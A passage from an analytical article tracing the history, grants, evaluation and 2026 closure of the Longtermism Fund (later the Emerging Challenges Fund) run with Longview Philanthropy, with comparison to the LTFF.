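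Sempere also asked the founders to say more about the fund's managers and why they were the right choice. The short descriptions on the fund's page suggested that none had much of a background in AI or biosecurity, and he thought AI grants in particular could be "gnarly to evaluate". His concern bore directly on the case for the fund, since expert grantmaking was one of the three reasons to give to it.

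Townsend did not dispute Sempere's description of the managers. He replied that the fund planned to rely on outside experts, including those at Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. This is a normal way to run a small grantmaker, since few organisations can employ a specialist in everything.

But this answer made the fungibility problem harder. If Longview relied on Open Philanthropy to judge AI organisations, it would tend to choose ones that Open Philanthropy already liked and might well have funded itself. It would also be less likely to find organisations that large funders had missed. One of the two funders Townsend named also stopped operating before the Longtermism Fund paid out its first grants.

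Independent advisers were a better remedy. Townsend found that, for one of the fund's technical grants, Longview had consulted the charity's previous funder and two independent advisers, whom he considered among the best qualified people he could think of. He could follow the reasoning and found no important gaps in it. But his own team had no direct experience in that technical area, so he too had to take most of the key premises on trust.

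## From the first grants to the fund's closure

Giving What We Can announced the Longtermism Fund's first grants on 20 December 2022, four months after the launch. By then 295 donors had given just over $175,000, an average of about $590 each, and Longview had divided it among four organisations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) received $70,000, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio $60,000, the General Longtermism Team at the think tank Rethink Priorities $30,000, and the Council on Strategic Risks $15,000 for its nuclear weapons work. The founders had listed CHAI and the Council as likely grantees in August. The other two organisations on that list, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and GovAI, received nothing in either of the first two rounds.

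Longview chose CHAI for its record of training alignment researchers and developing the field in universities. Longview expected the money to pay for graduate students, affiliated researchers and infrastructure for their work. A newcomer could follow that reasoning, but Giving What We Can did not explain how much difference $70,000 would make to an institute of CHAI's size.

### The second round and the spread across causes

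In August 2023 Giving What We Can announced five more grants, totaling $562,000. AI work received $330,000 of this. Longview gave $220,000 to ARC Evals (now METR), a project that tested whether new AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, because of its early progress and its plan for contributing to AI governance. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate GPT-4 and Claude before their release. The remaining $110,000 went to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard University for interpretability research, which studies how AI systems work internally. Longview cited excellent reviews of their earlier work and expected them to spend the money mainly on a computing cluster and graduate students.

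The ARC Evals grant fit the fund's promise of legibility. Giving What We Can could explain the approach in two steps: find out whether a large new system is capable of catastrophic acts before it is released, and if it is, require strong guarantees that it will not carry them out. Donors had to take the Harvard grant more on trust, because they could not read the reviews or see who had written them.

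Giving What We Can sorted all nine grants by focus area:

| Focus area | December 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $70,000 (40%) | $330,000 (59%) |
| Biosecurity | $60,000 (34%) | $180,000 (32%) |
| Nuclear security | $15,000 (9%) | $52,000 (9%) |
| Longtermist ideas | $30,000 (17%) | – |
| Total | $175,000 | $562,000 |

The only grant in the category of longtermist ideas went to Rethink Priorities, for research on which existential risk projects deserved support. Neither round funded an organisation that promoted longtermism to the public, although the founders had used such promotion as their example of work that needed many donors.

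The fund had deliberately spread its first grants across several causes, in proportions meant to represent how it might spend money in future. Giving What We Can explained that even expert grantmakers were very unsure which risk the next dollar would do most to reduce. It expected to keep supporting a variety of causes unless one offered notably better opportunities for a long time, in which case it would probably prioritize cost-effectiveness over variety.

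Uncertainty is a weaker reason for spreading the grants than it seems. Any of the causes could have used the full $175,000, so a donor who wanted to do the most expected good could have given it all to whichever option looked best, even if the ranking was uncertain. Giving What We Can also said the spread would show donors a range of approaches, which may have been a better reason for a new fund trying to attract people with different views about the risks.

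Some of the second-round grants were also relevant to the worry that the fund would merely replace other people's money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme received $100,000 for a project on discouraging states from developing biological weapons. It could spend the money only on that project, which was unlikely to go ahead otherwise. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics received $80,000 towards the salary of a director of research and administration. The center's government and foundation grants generally covered research but not posts like this one. Longview was already finding a few gaps left by larger funders, sooner than the founders had expected. The fifth grant, $52,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, paid for workshops on how a conflict might escalate to nuclear war.

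By August 2023 the fund had raised over $750,000 from 598 donors. The number of donors had doubled since December, and the amount raised had more than quadrupled. Longview had allocated $737,000 of it across the nine grants.

### The late report and the wrong payout date

The second report came eight months after the first, instead of the planned six. When a reader asked about the timing of the next round in a comment on the launch announcement, Townsend and colleagues replied that they hoped to publish the report the following week, with an explanation of the delay.

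Giving What We Can apologised in that report for publishing two months later than it would have liked, and attributed the delay partly to the process of paying the grants. It also admitted in a footnote that it should not have told donors the first grants would be paid in January 2023. At the time, the fund was still checking the recipients and drawing up grant agreements, so staff did not fully control the date. For the second round, they waited to publish until every recipient had passed the checks.

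Donors rely on a fund's reports to know what has happened to their donations, and the first report had given them a date that staff could not guarantee. The amounts were small, though, and nobody suggested that money had gone missing.

### The separation of November 2023

Giving What We Can had meanwhile started to evaluate the organisations whose judgement it relied on when recommending charities and funds. It surveyed 16 fundraising organisations, and six named Longview as an evaluator they did not yet rely on but would consider relying on after a positive review. Only one evaluator was named more often.

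Giving What We Can was poorly placed to conduct that review while it was also writing the fund's publicity. Partway through the evaluation, it stopped handling the fund's communications, and Longview took full ownership of the fund. Townsend acknowledged that his team had been slow to tell Longview exactly what it was evaluating, partly because the fund's future was unsettled when the evaluation began.

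Past donors heard about the change on 28 November 2023. The main practical difference was that Longview would now publish its own grant reports. Townsend wrote that the grantmaking would not materially change. The fund also became the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), though Townsend's report gives no reason for the new name. Giving What We Can stepped back so that it could judge Longview independently, not to avoid being associated with longtermism.

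Handing over the communications reduced the conflict of interest but could not remove it, because Townsend was still assessing a fund that his employer had started, run by a grantmaker his employer had picked.

### How the evaluation worked

Two researchers each spent about one working week on every organisation they evaluated. Much of that time went to planning, internal discussion and correspondence rather than examining grants.

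The researchers saw some private information about every grant the fund had made, and almost the whole internal case for several. They also looked at six grants or investigations from Longview's other work, because a donation to the fund might free up money for that work. Longview withheld some sensitive details, and the researchers could not publish much of what they saw.

Townsend described two grants without naming the recipients. The first, from the fund, was the technical grant that Longview had consulted independent advisers about. Another funder had referred it to Longview, which made part of the money conditional on how the first year went. The second was several years old and came from Longview's other grantmaking. Longview had forecast what the recipient would achieve, and the researchers checked the forecasts against public information. The recipient had done at least as well as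 Longview expected.

This second case is the strongest evidence in the evaluation because it compared a prediction with a result, but it involved a single grant, made before the fund existed. Longview did not always make forecasts, and it had stopped checking them except when deciding whether to renew a grant.

The researchers knew little about how Longview turned proposals down, having seen only one grant that it considered thoroughly and then did not fund. This makes it hard to judge whether Longview was choosing well among its options. They also found that the investigations varied in depth, and that in at least one, Longview hardly discussed how large the grant should be.

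Unlike the LTFF, Longview had no numerical threshold for funding. It ranked its current options informally and funded those at the top, while considering whether to save the money or pass an opportunity to another funder. Townsend's team raised the lack of a threshold with Longview and came to think the approach might be right for an organisation that made relatively few grants. Maintaining a precise threshold would have taken time away from finding and investigating opportunities.

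### The verdict and the missing case against the grants

Giving What We Can recommended the ECF as a top-rated fund. Townsend's team considered Longview's process solid, found its grants "plausibly highly cost-effective", and knew of no clearly better option for reducing global catastrophic risks. The team thought the LTFF had more room to improve its processes, but recommended it too.

The verdict supports more confidence in Longview's process than in its grants' results, as Townsend acknowledged. Experts in the field often disagree about whether a particular grant does good or harm, and many of the projects were too new to have a track record.

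Townsend's main criticism of the fund's communications was that its public reports left out possible downsides and arguments against the grants. Longview had considered such points in almost every case where the researchers could see its internal reasoning. Townsend attributed the omission largely to his own organisation, Giving What We Can, which had written the reports. He also found that the LTFF gave donors less information overall but was more even-handed.

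The August 2023 report illustrates the problem. SoGive, a charity research group, had recently published a post about the Nuclear Threat Initiative's financial reserves, which might have made a donor wonder whether the organization needed another $100,000. Giving What We Can responded in a footnote that the grant was restricted to work that probably would not happen otherwise, and that the fund had taken no view on SoGive's findings. The response was reasonable, but donors who skipped the footnotes would not have learned about the concern from the report.

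The omission was serious because the fund had set out to explain its reasoning better than the LTFF did. Donors could see why Longview liked each recipient but not what its reservations were, so they had little basis for disagreeing.

### Longview's own management, 2024 and 2025

Longview Philanthropy made the fund's grants larger and gave it a clearer role. It listed about $1.29 million in grants for 2024. Of this, $733,000 went to six civil society organisations in the European Union, almost as much as the nine grants of the first two rounds combined. Regulators had invited the six organisations to help draft the EU AI Act's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the Act.

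Longview thought these grants especially suitable for the ECF because the groups needed independence, the work was important and easy to explain, and the fund could pay quickly. The rest of the 2024 money went to the Council on Strategic Risks ($210,000), the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($150,000 each), and the Pacific Forum ($50,000), which convenes unofficial talks between the United States and China.

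The 2024 list also included three grants from 2023 that had not appeared in the August report: $100,000 to the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, $50,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, and $20,000 for research at Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute on protecting nuclear decisions from bias. Longview added a short account of what each 2023 grant had led to, because the earlier reports were published too soon to include results.

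At the launch, an organisation could qualify for a grant either by being legible or by needing many donors. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) set out different rules in November 2025. Legibility was now required, and recipients "often, though not always" also benefited from having many donors. Promoting longtermist ideas was no longer among the fund's stated aims.

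Longview made six grants from the ECF in 2025. They supported AI governance in the United States and Europe, discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and research on AI capabilities, biological misuse and the wider effects of rapid AI progress. Longview described them as "made from the $1.5M contributed by 2,171 donors in 2025".

The donor count in that sentence is probably a total since the launch. The same post refers to the fund's "2,000+ individual donors", and Longview gave a similar lifetime figure when the fund closed. If 2,171 people had given in 2025 alone, that would be nearly everyone who had ever donated. The $1.5 million must cover a shorter period, because the fund had already granted about $2.2 million by the end of 2024.

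Some of the 2025 money came from Giving What We Can's other donors, through its Risks and Resilience Fund. Giving What We Can had created this fund in November 2023 as a default choice for people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks without comparing funds. It planned to divide the money equally between the ECF and the LTFF, so many of the ECF's supporters may never have chosen it by name. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists transfers to the ECF from March to October 2025 that total roughly $600,000 at that year's exchange rates. If Longview included these transfers in its $1.5 million, they made up about two fifths of it.

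The ECF was still a small part of Longview's work. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025, more than thirty times what the ECF took in. It encouraged anyone giving over $100,000 to ask about its private funds, which could support confidential or riskier projects because their reports went only to donors. Longview was also growing, and expected to have ten grantmakers for AI and nuclear weapons going into 2026.

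### The fund closes

In November 2025 Longview was still asking the public for donations to spend on organisations it would investigate in 2026. By mid-July 2026 it had announced that the ECF was closing and had stopped taking new donations. Donations already in progress would count towards a final round if they reached Giving What We Can by 30 September.

Longview explained that running a public fund well across several causes took sustained time and attention, and that its "comparative advantage lies in advising major donors". The figures for 2025 make this plausible. The 2023 separation had probably added to the work, because Longview then had to write the grant reports as well.

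More than 2,000 people had donated since the launch, and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million. The published grants from 2022 to 2024 account for about $2.2 million of that. The remaining $1.3 million or more is consistent with what Longview reported raising in 2025.

Longview planned to publish a final grant report later in 2026. On 21 November its closure notice still described the report as forthcoming, and Longview had apparently not yet published it.

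The LTFF closed in the same year. EA Funds announced the closure on 11 August 2026, the day it launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the outgoing managers explained that the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that many more funders were making AI safety grants than when the LTFF began in 2017. Some of the grants he had been most excited about were also legally complicated or could have harmed the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. EA Funds gave the successor a new name because it thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, who were leaving.

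The managers decided to spend about $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining money on existing applications and longtermist projects, and to give about $0.9 million to the new fund. Much of the $2.8 million would go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform started by the former LTFF manager Oliver Habryka. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants for that round.

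### What Giving What We Can offers donors now

With the two closures, Giving What We Can lost both funds it had relied on in this area. The Risks and Resilience Fund remains open, and Longview suggested it to former ECF donors but noted that Longview had not evaluated the fund in depth. Donations that arrived before October 2026 would go to the final rounds of the ECF and the LTFF.

Giving What We Can has not decided where later donations will go. It had hoped to assess several grantmakers in 2026, but of the eight it approached, only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* gives December as the target date for the results. Even if the results are good, the nuclear fund will not receive all the money from the last quarter of 2026, because Giving What We Can wants to serve donors with different views about which risks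 matter most. It will hold the rest until it has evaluated more grantmakers in early 2027, and expects to return to quarterly grants from the second quarter. If no grantmaker passes, its researchers will probably choose recipients themselves after consulting experts.

Donors who do not want to wait can give through the same platform to the nuclear fund, the Transformative AI Fund or the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Giving What We Can lists all three but recommends none, because it has not evaluated them. It does not apply its favourable view of the LTFF to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and a somewhat different remit, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.
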